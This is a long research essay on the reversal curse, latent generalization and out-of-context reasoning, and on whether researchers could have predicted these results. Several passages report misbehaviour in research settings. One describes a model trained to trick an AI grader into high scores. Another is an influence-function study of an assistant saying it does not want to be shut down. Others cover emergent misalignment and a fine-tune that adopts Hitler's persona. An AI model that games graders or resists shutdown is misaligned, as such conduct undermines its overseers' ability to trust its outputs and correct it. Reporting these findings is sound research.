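The edits usually still worked when the statements were reworded. In an early version of the experiments, the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 88.6% of their paraphrases. But Meng and colleagues noted as a limitation that the associations they edited are "directional". The model stores a statement about the Space Needle separately from its reverse, so changing both takes two edits. This is nearly the lookup view, and it was published before anyone named the reversal curse. They presented it as a limit on what one edit can do, not as a prediction about what models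 learn from text.

A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, explored this limit. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica. When the prompt left out the tower's name, it wrote about the Colosseum. The author swapped subject and object in many examples, mostly with GPT-2, and always got this result. Describing the subject instead of naming it didn't work either. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model still answered French if the prompt identified her only by one of her films.

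The author concluded from these tests that what people see as one fact may be several facts for a transformer, and that models that read in both directions may be different. This is a more general conclusion than Meng's team had drawn, and I know of nothing else published before September 2023 that states the general idea so plainly. But the tests were informal, with no counts and no comparison with a random name.

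Editing a model also differs from training it. ROME is designed to leave unrelated keys alone, and a reversed prompt doesn't contain the name that the new entry responds to. The formula therefore makes the edit very likely to fail on reversed prompts, whatever the model would have learned from reading about the tower's move. The tests do show that the model doesn't use the edited entry to answer reversed questions, which is evidence against a single record shared by both directions. But ordinary training changes all the layers at once, and it could in principle have written an entry for each direction.

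According to *But is it really in Rome?*, many people were surprised to hear about these limits. The word "generalization" probably contributed to the surprise. Meng's team used it for edits that still work when the prompt is paraphrased, but readers could easily take it to mean that the model has fully learned the new fact.

### Estimating what a sentence teaches

In August 2023, a month before the reversal paper, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published evidence about ordinary pretraining in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They asked how a model's answers would change if its training data included one more piece of text. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for every piece, so they used influence functions, which estimate the change from the finished model.

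A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the existing data hold the weight at θ₀, and the loss rises by (h/2)(θ − θ₀)² if the weight moves away. Now add a new example with a small importance ε, whose own loss has slope g at θ₀. The total loss is lowest where

h(θ − θ₀) + εg = 0

so the weight shifts by −εg/h. If the log-probability of some answer rises by s for each unit of θ, it changes by

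−ε × s × g / h

The new example has a large influence if it pushes strongly on a weight that affects the answer and the rest of the data constrain that weight only weakly. In a language model, s and g are lists of billions of slopes, and h is a matrix far too large to compute. Much of the paper is about approximating h.

Without h, this is the product of two gradients that explains, in the loss-usefulness account, why training doesn't produce a habit of reversal. Grosse and colleagues had in effect estimated a corrected version of that product in real models with 810 million to 52 billion weights.

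They noticed the asymmetry by searching the pretraining data. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before they gave the name. This might only mean that the order is more common, as Grosse (2023), in *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk given that December, pointed out. So the team made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They then wrote various training sentences and estimated how much each would help a model complete the statement with Pfaff's name:

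- Rewording the sentence barely changed its influence, provided the name still came last.
- Removing the name left almost no influence.
- Putting the name first lowered the influence, but not to zero.
- Cutting that reversed sentence down to the name alone left its influence unchanged.

So the reversed sentence would make the model slightly more likely to write "Zorald Pfaff" without teaching it who governed Astrobia. The bare name is a control, like the random names in the later experiments on invented celebrities. The team found the same pattern for gleem, an invented substance made of hydrogenium and oxium.

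The effect also appeared in translation. When the model had to translate an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Mandarin, most of the 100 most influential texts had English first and Mandarin second. Grosse and colleagues say that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, the score falls only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 0.096 for the English in the original order and 0.010 in the reversed one, which is close to a factor of ten. So the effect wasn't limited to sentences of the form "A is B", where people later argued about what "is" means.

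The paper also proposes a mechanism, a mismatch between reading a name and writing it. The lower layers do most of the reading and the upper layers most of the writing, so an update to one doesn't directly change the other. Wang and Sun built their binding account around much the same mismatch two years later.

### How close this was to a forecast

In the December talk, Grosse said the reversal experiments validated something "we had hypothesized". That is fair, although the August paper is more cautious. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes near the model's final weights. The team warned in the paper that models might still learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes that the method can't capture, and they had not trained any model to test this.

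Berglund and colleagues write that the August results "would predict" that a model pretrained on facts in only one direction would not generalize to the other, and they describe their own fine-tuning experiment as a test of a closely related prediction. But they wrote this after they knew how the test had come out. They had also found the effect independently, so they weren't setting out to test someone else's prediction.

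The method itself was a reason for caution because it depends on a chain of approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. One reason they give is that a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably correspond to a change in its behaviour. The estimates turned out to be right about word order, but nobody could have been sure of that in August 2023.

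I would call the August paper a hypothesis with strong evidence behind it, just short of a forecast. It gave a direction, a mechanism and a control, but it didn't say what accuracy or probability a newly trained model would show, and it left open the possibility that reversal would work. The remark about directional edits and the LessWrong post are further from a forecast. Both say that models store the two orders separately, and a reader could have inferred that training on one order might not teach the other, but neither draws that conclusion. The key-value research suggests why the conclusion might be true, but a reader would need still more steps to reach it.

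Nobody seems to have put these findings together before the experiment. They came from separate lines of research, and there was an obvious reason to doubt each one. The neurons might combine, the edits weren't training, and the influence estimates were only approximate. But these doubts were different enough that if one proved justified, the others would be no more likely to. Someone who had read all of this work in early September 2023 could have given reversal a low probability with some confidence.

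### The same paper on abstract generalization

Most of this work has little bearing on whether models can infer latent facts. The exception is again the paper by Grosse and colleagues, which found that generalization became more abstract as models grew. In one test, an AI assistant had said it didn't want its developers to shut it down. For the smallest model, the most influential texts merely shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, they included a scene with the computer HAL from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010* and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

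Language also made less difference in larger models. The team translated the same exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the most influential English texts affected the translations. These texts had essentially no effect in the smallest model, but Grosse reported that in the largest their influence was as strong as on the English original.

The paper is also relevant to the Pangolin experiment, in which a model trained on a description of a chatbot answered in German. When the assistant played a dangerous AI, the texts that most influenced the largest model were almost all articles about the risks of powerful AI. The team took this as evidence that models learn from explicit descriptions of how certain kinds of agent behave, as well as by imitating examples. A reader in August might well have expected a large model to act on a description of Pangolin.

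The hidden cities are a different case, because each of those influential texts shared a recognizable theme with the answer, whereas a single distance from Sydney has very little to do with Paris. The method also isn't well suited to the problem, since it estimates the effect of each text separately, near the final weights, and may miss learning that requires many weights to change together. Influence was spread over many texts, with none dominating, which is compatible with models adding up scattered clues but doesn't show that they do. The paper doesn't test a fact that follows only from many texts taken together, and it doesn't address whether a model that takes risks would call itself a risk-taker.

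Suppose a well-informed reader in September 2023 gave reversal a probability of 0.1 and, for lack of strong evidence, gave the inference of latent facts 0.5. The Brier score would be (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. That is better than the coin-flipper's 0.25 but much worse than the discriminating forecaster's 0.01, and all of the improvement over the coin-flipper comes from the reversal question. To do better, the reader would have had to take the results on abstraction as a sign that models could also infer latent facts, which was a reasonable guess that the evidence could not yet support.

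## What researchers wrote down before the results

By early September 2023, there was enough published evidence to forecast that reversal would fail, but that doesn't show that anyone did. The best evidence of what people expected is a dated forecast posted before the result. The design of an experiment is weaker evidence, because it shows only what the experimenters thought possible. Recollections are weaker still, since people who know how an experiment came out tend to overrate how well they could have predicted it.

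No dated forecast of both results appears in Evans's December 2023 talk, in two long interviews with Evans from 2024 and 2026, or in the post announcing *Connecting the Dots* and its comments. Prediction markets or the papers' appendices might contain one. Most expectations that people recorded or recalled concern only one of the results, and many were wrong.

### An accidental discovery

The group that named the reversal curse came across it without setting out to test reversal, one of the paper's authors explained on LessWrong. They were studying what models can infer from training data, in the same project that produced the Pangolin experiment. According to the same author, two other projects had independently found the curse in some form at about the same time: the work on influence functions by Grosse and colleagues, and a study by David Krueger's group of how models learn which definitions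 to trust. Allen-Zhu and Li were the fourth group to report it. The author thought that anyone who started exploring the area would run into it.

The curse was therefore easy to find, but not necessarily easy to predict. Experimenters can't have forecast an effect that they discovered by accident, and accidental discoveries like this have continued. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, an interview that Qureshi recorded in the summer of 2026, Evans describes one that the team made while investigating something else. A model trained to answer questions with bird names that fell out of use after the 19th century began to behave as if it were living in that century. When asked about recent inventions, it might mention the electric telegraph.

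The experiments that followed the discovery of the curse were deliberate, so their design is some evidence of what the group expected. The group included facts about thirty celebrities in both orders because it thought these might help the model to reverse the other facts. This shows that it thought reversal might work under favourable conditions, but not that it thought success likely. It had already seen reversal fail, and experimenters who expect a failure also have good reason to include such help, because a failure is more convincing if they have tried hard to prevent it.

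After the paper came out, some people called the result "pretty unsurprising", while others said they would have predicted the opposite. Nanda's explanation in terms of one-way lookups appeared three days later. Someone who works on the internals of language models may well have found the result natural, but that is easy to say once the answer is public. Max H came closest to making a forecast in the discussion, predicting that order would matter less for facts that a strong model had learned in pretraining. This prediction went beyond the paper's experiments, so it could be tested, and GPT-4's trouble with *Pride and Prejudice* suggests that it was wrong.

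The curse also gave the group a possible explanation of why the Pangolin experiment had needed paraphrases. In the December talk, Evans suggested that models don't really absorb a fact unless they see it in several orders. This explanation came after the result and doesn't fully account for it. A plain description such as "Pangolin responds in German" already puts the name before the language, the order the test required, so the reversal curse alone doesn't explain why hundreds of copies of that sentence failed.

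### What the evidence suggested in December 2023

Evans gave this talk on 9 December 2023, eleven weeks after the reversal paper and about six months before the team submitted *Connecting the Dots* on 20 June 2024. It is a good record of what a leading researcher in the area knew before the experiments on latent facts were published, and most of it would have led a listener to expect poor results from them.

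In the chatbot experiments, models that needed only one fact from training did almost as well as when that fact was in the prompt. When they had to combine two facts, that a company made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, they did much worse, though still better than chance. Anyone who extrapolated this decline to the coin experiment, which required a hundred or more flips, would have expected complete failure.

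Evans also presented preliminary results, which showed small effects. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned a Llama model on statements that a model being graded by another language model can get a high score by inserting text that tricks the grader, then prompted it to write a film review that would score well. The trick appeared in 4% of its reviews and never in those of a model without this fine-tuning. It also never appeared when the prompt said a human would do the grading. When the prompt called for as low a score as possible, which the training statements never mentioned, the model sometimes inserted a request for a huge negative number. So the model had learned something more general than a fixed response, but Evans said the effect didn't generalize very far.

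In the other experiment, a model learned from examples to refuse medical questions. None of the examples was about toes, and the model also trained on separate statements that it should give advice about toes. These statements made it more likely to help somebody with a broken toe, but it still refused nearly every time. Evans said that larger models didn't seem to show stronger effects, and that scale had mattered less for out-of-context reasoning than the team had expected.

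In the same talk, Evans also gave a reason for optimism. He thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve a hundred separate facts one after another while answering a question, but suggested that it might already have combined them during training. Treutlein's team later concluded that roughly this had happened. However, Evans gave no odds, so he didn't forecast either strong or weak out-of-context reasoning. He sensibly considered the consequences of both. Strong reasoning would undermine attempts to filter the training text, while weak reasoning would mean that models had to write down any new plans, where people could read them.

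In the LessWrong discussion of the reversal curse, one of the paper's authors gave inferring a coin's bias from flips scattered across many training documents as an example of reasoning that a model's basic pattern recognition wouldn't automatically provide. This is very close to the later coin experiment. The author seemed, if anything, to expect the inference to be difficult, but didn't say whether a model would succeed.

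### A poll reported from memory

In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2024), an interview given about two months after *Connecting the Dots* came out, Evans said that most of the results had been surprising. Evans had informally asked various alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do this kind of reasoning, and for most of the results they had said no.

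These researchers answered in advance, so the poll is better evidence than someone's memory of their own opinion. But the only surviving record is Evans's summary, which gives no names, numbers, dates or probabilities and doesn't specify which results the researchers expected to succeed. People who have found something new also have an incentive to remember that others doubted it. Evans acknowledged wanting "harder evidence" that the results were surprising.

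If the summary is right, a researcher who was correct about reversal might still have scored poorly overall. Someone who gave reversal a probability of 0.1 and latent facts a probability of 0.3 would have a Brier score of (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 0.25, no better than the coin-flipper. Someone who judged both tasks by how hard they would be for a person might have said 0.9 for reversal and 0.1 for latent facts, and would have scored 0.81, far worse than the pessimist or the optimist. There is no record of anyone holding exactly this pair of views, but the reader mentioned earlier expected reversal to work, and most of the people Evans asked seem to have thought latent facts unlikely to work.

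The experimenters are harder to classify. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues wrote that they had picked their tasks on the intuition that out-of-context reasoning could work for them, yet Evans, who was on the team, was surprised by most of the results. Both can be true, because an experiment can be worth running even if it will probably fail. If the team had given each of the five tasks an independent 30% chance, the chance of all five succeeding would have been about 1 in 400. The tasks weren't independent, though, since a model that can infer one kind of latent fact can probably infer others. The team also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks and the tests until they worked. So the five successes don't show that a confident forecast would have been justified, but they do suggest that the team's intuition about which tasks to try was good.

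Many people found the results less surprising once they had an explanation. After suggesting that fine-tuning connects a name to a concept the model already has, Byrnes wrote, "I now think your results are unsurprising". The word "now" matters because the statement doesn't cover what Byrnes would have said earlier. When the interviewer raised this explanation, Evans thought it might well be part of the answer, but argued that a result can have an explanation and still be surprising. Models may have a way to solve a problem that training isn't guaranteed to find.

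In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one reviewer of *Connecting the Dots* wrote, "I would not have predicted this", despite having come to see the result as natural. The reviewer reasoned that the general solution is simpler and more efficient than memorizing the examples, and that gradient updates can lead towards it, at least if the model represents the latent fact in a suitably simple way. The idea that training prefers simple solutions was already years old, but the reviewer seems to have lacked a reason to expect that this preference would prevail in a real language model.

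Later experiments show that expectations have shifted. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a dataset of 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music, none of which identified him on its own. A model fine-tuned to give these facts as its own answers said that its name was Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, which the team had carefully left out of the training data. This time the team was looking for the effect. It wanted to know whether harmless data could still produce a badly behaved model, so it must have thought that a model could put the clues together. Evans also said that the team had "played around with things a bit" to get the experiment to work, so the design is evidence of a plausible hunch rather than a confident prediction.

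### One guess posted before its test

The discussion of *Connecting the Dots* contains a forecast in the strict sense, but on a smaller question. A reader asked whether a model's definition of a function would agree with its outputs for new inputs. For example, if the model had learned the function slightly wrong, its definition and outputs might be wrong in the same way.

Treutlein posted two guesses before checking. The first was that models that accurately computed a function outside the trained range would also tend to define it well. The second was that a model's outputs would fit the true function at least as well as they fitted the definitions it wrote, because its mistakes looked more like noise or calculation errors than like a wrong formula. Treutlein admitted to being unsure, then ran the test that found the weak correlation of 0.16. The second guess held in the one case Treutlein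 examined closely.

The exchange was informal, and the first guess was loosely worded. A correlation of 0.16 is positive, so Treutlein could claim to have been right, but most people who read that two things "correlate" would expect a stronger link. Choosing a threshold beforehand, such as "above 0.4", would have settled whether the guess was right. Still, both guesses came from an idea about how these models go wrong and were public before the test, and one of them did badly. None of the broader explanations of the two main results has a comparable record of predictions made before those results.

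The same team's guesses about larger models are harder to check. In their post, Treutlein and colleagues thought out-of-context reasoning would probably improve with model size. In the 2024 interview, Evans guessed that future models might not be much better at these specific tasks. Both could be right, since the ability could improve in general without improving much on these tasks. But the researchers didn't specify a model, a date or a size of improvement in either case, so almost any later result would be compatible with both guesses.

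### Asking people who don't know the answer

Researchers' expectations are better documented for emergent misalignment, the finding that models trained on insecure code misbehave on unrelated topics. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the researchers who discovered the effect surveyed experts before publishing. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team asked people to predict the result without telling them it had found something surprising. He said the respondents did not expect the result, and that he knows of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted it.

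This method works even for accidental discoveries, because only the people who answer need to be unaware of the result. The group that found the reversal curse could have used it at any time before 21 September 2023 by asking a simple question: after a model learns that Daphne Barrington directed a film, how likely is it to name her, without a list of options, when asked who the director was? The group could also have described the coin whose flips are scattered over many documents and asked for a second probability. Nobody had run the coin experiment yet, but the group could have saved the answers until somebody did.

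A survey of this kind is weakened because being asked for a prediction is itself a clue. Researchers seldom ask colleagues to predict dull results, so a suspicious respondent might shift towards the stranger answer. That makes the failure to expect emergent misalignment more striking. Conducting surveys only after finding something odd will also make forecasters look worse than they are. Including questions about experiments with ordinary results would fix both problems and show whether respondents could tell the cases apart.

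Surveys record what people expect but not necessarily why. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues tried to give reasons as well. The commenter thought that misalignment is not special and that models generalize any trait from training in proportion to how closely a new situation resembles the training examples. They therefore predicted that training a model to give bad answers to innocent questions would not get it to answer harmful questions it had learned to refuse, unless the training data included some answers to questions of that kind. They said they included the predictions so that people could use them to judge the idea. The comment was only a few paragraphs on a public forum, and anyone with a view about reversal or latent facts could have done the same in 2022.

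## Later experiments on which the views disagree

Every view now has some explanation of the reversal curse, so the curse itself is little help in choosing between them, and new cases can help more. Few of the later experiments were designed to compare these views, so we have to rely partly on judgement to decide what each view implies about a case, and it is easy to be generous to a view once the result is known.

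### Making the model recover the name

The lookup view and the loss-usefulness account both explain the reversal curse by the direction of prediction. Both therefore imply that a model also trained to predict "Daphne Barrington" from the words after her name should start answering reversed questions. The world-model view gives no reason to expect this training to make a difference, because a model with one record per fact should fill in that record with either kind of training. The theorems about simple weights don't cover this kind of training.

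In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on GLM, a family of models that can learn by ordinary next-token prediction or by blank-filling. In blank-filling, the training program hides a stretch of text and the model restores it from the words on both sides. Llama models can't normally use later text, so the team changed their attention to allow it during fine-tuning, then changed it back for the test. All the models learned name-first facts about the invented celebrities.

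| Model | Training | Name given, description wanted | Description given, name wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank-filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank-filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| Llama 7B | Altered | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |
| Llama 13B | Altered | 66.0% | 71.7% |

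The remedy did not work on facts stated with the description first. It made the right description more probable after a name, but the models were hardly any better at writing it out. Lv and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining that one person fits many descriptions, so a name alone does not determine which one to give.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept next-token prediction but trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with its pieces in reverse order. Nanda had expected training on reversed text to work, and it did, but only when the pieces were the right size.

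One test used invented names made of two, three or five code words. The models learned every pair of names in one order and half of the pairs in the reverse order too. They then had to produce the reversals they had not seen.

| Pieces that stayed intact in the reversed text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversed text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single words | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
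| Random chunks of up to 2 words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
| Random chunks of up to 3 words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random chunks of up to 5 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the order of individual words turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". A model that treated both as names for the same woman would have had no trouble with longer names.

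In the tests on invented biographies, models trained on reversed text that kept each name in its original order gave the full name 99.0% of the time when prompted with all six details about a person, but gave the surname alone only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on text with the order of all the words reversed never gave the full name but gave the surname 99.3% of the time. In both cases, the models could start only with the part of the name that had come first in the reversed text. No method let them name a person from a birth date alone. Some people probably share a birth date, but that wouldn't reduce accuracy to zero. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this failure to the name coming near the end of the reversed biography, so that the model ties it to all the preceding details jointly.

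This is what one would expect on the lookup view, since an entry responds to a particular stretch of text and promotes particular tokens. A defender of world models could attribute the surname result to difficulty writing names, but if the language model had a record of Anya Briar Forger that contained her birth date, it should have been able to find the record from that date.

Training on reversed text also partly solved the problem that blank-filling had not. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 trained on text reversed in random chunks of up to 25 tokens, long enough to hold a description, gave the right description for 70.0% of the description-first facts, compared with 4.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. So blank-filling can't have failed only because many descriptions fit a person.

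The gains were smaller on real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text. Training with reversed text used the same amount of computing as standard training but half as much distinct text. Given a parent's name and ten tries, the standard model named the celebrity child 3.9% of the time, and the best model trained with reversed text did so 10.4% of the time.

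### Reading both sides without recovering the name

Blank-filling lets a model use the text after a name and also requires it to predict the name from that text. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* separated these two changes using models that, like BERT, learn by filling in hidden words. The altered training never hid the first entity of a fact. It still hid the relation and the second entity, and the model still read every sentence in both directions.

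If bidirectional reading builds a single record of each fact, the model should keep some ability to reverse facts after this change. The lookup view and the loss-usefulness account imply that it should keep none, because training no longer requires the step from the second entity to the first.

| Facts | Ordinary hiding | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 0% |
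| Comparisons of made-up creatures | 60.2% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 0% |

A second method in the same paper helps to test whether these models failed only because they never learned to write the names. It gives an autoregressive model two copies of a sentence, the first with a word blanked out and the second complete, and computes the loss on the second copy. If the first copy hides Barrington's name, the model has to infer it from the film before writing it in the second, but if the first copy shows her name, the model still has to write it but can copy it. On the simple relations, accuracy again fell to 0% when the first copy always showed the name. So practice at writing a name isn't enough, and the model must practise recovering it from the other entity.

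The models that fill in blanks did not reliably learn to reverse the simple relations when training hid only the first entity. They succeeded consistently only when it hid both entities. Neither the lookup view nor the loss-usefulness account predicts the unreliable results, since hiding the first entity trained the models to recover it from the second.

Part of the difficulty may be that training and test put the blank in different places. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that a model trained to complete "___ is B" has learned to find A to the left of B, while the test, "B is ___", asks for A on the right. Practice at one needn't help with the other. The paper shows how it can in a one-layer model where position affects only attention. There, a token B at position j adds

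α(i, j) × Y[A, B]

to the score of A at the blank position i. Here α is the attention that the blank pays to B, and Y[A, B] is the strength of B as evidence for A, wherever the two stand. Training on "___ is B" increases Y[A, B], and the reversed question can then use the same number. This works only if the blank still attends to B when B is on its other side. The paper proves that the two attention scores are positively correlated on average, under assumptions that it describes as idealized.

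Shared storage of this sort doesn't contradict the evidence for separate entries. The two sentence orders share an entry, but that entry works only one way. Y[A, B] leads from B to A, while a separate number, Y[B, A], leads from A to B, and training must still create both. That agrees with the altered training above, and with the finding that a fact and its reverse produce very different internal activity even in models that can answer both. The models in that study did organize their entries differently. For the autoregressive model, the classifier mostly confused the step from a fact to its reverse with the step to an unrelated fact. For BERT, it mostly confused it with the step to another fact about the same first entity.

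*DiffER* (2026) found that masked diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, are also susceptible to the curse. It attributes this to training that hides only fragments of names, text that favours one order, and too few examples of inverse relations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) found that a model's design may allow it to answer in reverse, while a change to its weights that works for one name still fails for the other. This distinction would fit Nanda's view well. The paper's method for editing facts therefore installs an entry for each name.

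### Time to think

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On the lookup view, this gives them a way around the curse. A model can write down a name, recall the description that goes with it, compare that with the question and try another name if they don't match, so it should succeed about as often as it guesses the right name. If the model had a single record of the fact, it should retrieve the answer directly after a little reasoning. The other two views imply little about strict reversal here. On all four views, reasoning could help with questions that need several facts, since each written step adds another fact to the prompt.

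Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on new facts, showed it a few examples of useful reasoning, and then rewarded correct answers through reinforcement learning. One dataset described 350 invented categories. Using made-up words, it might teach a model the equivalent of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and the model would then have to answer that dogs are warm-blooded. On questions like this, the thinking model did about as well as a model with all the training text in its prompt.

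The skill also carried over to a second set of categories, on which the model had never practised reasoning. But adding rephrased and reversed facts to the training text for the first set did not improve performance on the second. This counts against the idea that enough reversed examples would teach a model to store facts in both directions generally.

Strict reversals, where the answer can't be inferred from any other fact, were much harder. On the invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model without thinking failed even with 16 attempts per question. Thinking raised accuracy above zero, but single-attempt accuracy remained low and well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt.

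One successful chain of reasoning closely fits the lookup view. The model had to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It generated the name Cassidy Hammond, retrieved the fact that Hammond was an architect, and rejected that candidate. It then rejected a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer, a choreographer and many others in the same way, and returned to Hammond and the mystery writer.

A search like this has poor odds. The dataset had 120 names. If a model tries n different names at random, and recognizes the right one with probability v when it comes up, its chance of success is about

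(n / 120) × v

With 20 names and a v of 0.8, that is 13%. The researchers had also helped the model by training it to write random names from the list. Without this training, Chaudhry and colleagues note, a model may never produce the right name.

Larger models seem to do far better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, thinking raised GPT-5's recall by 12 percentage points on direct questions and by 19 on reversed ones, cutting the gap from 9 points to 2. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model could complete in their original context but not otherwise recall. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the model couldn't complete even in that context. The paper concludes that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

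These results are compatible with Gemini's trouble with the invented celebrities, since the models may have seen many of the real facts in both orders. Real facts also come with more clues. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can list bands from the right city and decade and check each one, whereas nothing about an invented film suggests Barrington. Nobody seems to have repeated the controlled experiment on the newest models as of late 2026, so the small gap for GPT-5 doesn't show that scale has removed the curse.

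### Combining two facts

Combining facts is a fairer test of the views because none of them was devised to explain it. Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The model must then say where Russ's spouse was born without writing out any steps. If it has a world model, it should be able to answer. It should also be able to answer by chaining two lookups, provided the first happens in an earlier layer than the second.

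*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that models could learn the skill. The other 243 were for testing. All four models learned the separate facts and could combine them when allowed to write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the probability of answers in two of the models, and in both, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled among the questions, the same complete absence of learning as in the reversal experiments.

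The failure was too complete to be explained by the order of the layers that store the facts. If models stored facts in random layers, about half of the chains would be in a workable order by chance. The researchers also forced the right order by letting the first facts change only the early layers and the second facts only later ones, and the models still failed. Training the model to represent "Hay" partway through its computation didn't help either, because it learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

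The result changed when the model had already learned one of the facts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, or when it was released, without naming Scala. Across 63 types of question, the model answered about 20% correctly. It could recall almost all of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it correctly answered a little under a third of the questions for which it could probably recall both facts.

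The paper calls this success surprising. It tentatively attributes the failures to a mismatch between Hay as an output and Hay as an input, much like the one that Wang and Sun blame for the reversal curse. The choice of names complicates both explanations. The researchers used single-token names, such as "Hay", which Llama had already processed many times as both input and output in pretraining. Familiarity with the word evidently wasn't enough, and the model may need training on the person in both roles. This also weakens the suggestion, from work on simple weights, that models learn to link a name's two roles just by copying names.

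Real facts are easier still, and models have improved on them quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after the question, and without them it scored 46%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three steps perfectly when the prompt contained tables of all the facts and repeated the question, so recalling the facts seems to be harder than chaining them.

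The same post reports a test of one of the few dated forecasts in this area. In January 2023, Leo Gao, an AI researcher, predicted that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without written steps, and he posted questions based on this prediction on Manifold, a prediction-market site. One was whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both gave the correct answer, 92 + 76 = 168, in all of 128 attempts. A harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. Gemini got this right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt judged that Gao had been wrong on both questions.

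Gao's forecast was wrong, but it was far more useful than most of what people wrote about reversal or latent facts because it named a task and a deadline. Greenblatt says he expected models to do better on a related test, adding up many separate facts, but he didn't write the prediction down and doesn't remember exactly what it was.

### Training that spreads too far

Evans described to 80,000 Hours a model that was trained on old bird names and then behaved as if it lived in the 19th century. This raises a different question about how far a narrow lesson spreads. If training only added a lookup-table entry for questions about birds, there would be no reason to expect this behavior. The loss-usefulness account can say that training activated the model's existing idea of the 19th century, but the narrower idea of old-fashioned bird names would have lowered the loss just as well.

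The character view does better. Someone who uses those names without comment is quite likely to be writing in the 19th century, and such a writer would think of the telegraph as a recent invention. But the names would also suit a modern collector of antique bird books, who would answer questions about inventions normally. To predict the result, a forecaster would have had to decide beforehand which of the two the model would become.

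The harmless facts about Hitler allow fewer interpretations. If each of the 90 facts were only twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of anyone else, and the facts were independent, together they would multiply the odds that they describe him by about 10²⁷. The world-model view implies that a model could then identify him, and the character view adds that it would also express his opinions. The model did both. The result resembles the hidden-cities result, except that the model identified a person instead of a city, so it is weaker evidence of anything new than the bird names are.

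### How each view did

In this table, "right" means a fair reading of the view implies the result, "wrong" means it implies the opposite, and "silent" means it implies neither. The loss-usefulness column uses the most successful definition of usefulness, where an ability is useful if it lowers the fine-tuning loss or comes with an existing idea that does.

| Case | Result | One-way lookups | Loss-usefulness | Simple weights | World model or character |
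|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal after ordinary training | Failed | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Naming a hidden city | Worked | Silent | Right | Silent | Right |
| Reversal after blank-filling | Worked | Right | Right | Silent | Right |
| Reversal when the first entity is never hidden | Failed | Right | Right | Silent | Wrong |
| Reversal when only the first entity is hidden | Unreliable | Wrong | Wrong | Silent | Wrong |
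| Strict reversal with thinking | Mostly failed | Right | Silent | Silent | Wrong |
| Combining two invented facts | Failed | Wrong | Silent | Silent | Wrong |
| Combining an invented fact with a known one | Partly worked | Right | Right | Silent | Right |
| Old bird names | Spread widely | Silent | Silent | Silent | Right |

Several cells in the table could reasonably be scored the other way. The lookup view is wrong about combining two invented facts only if the result of one lookup can be used to start the next. If reading and writing a name use different representations, as Wang and Sun hold, the view is right about this case. They published this idea after the experiment, but they devised it to explain reversal, so it deserves some credit here.

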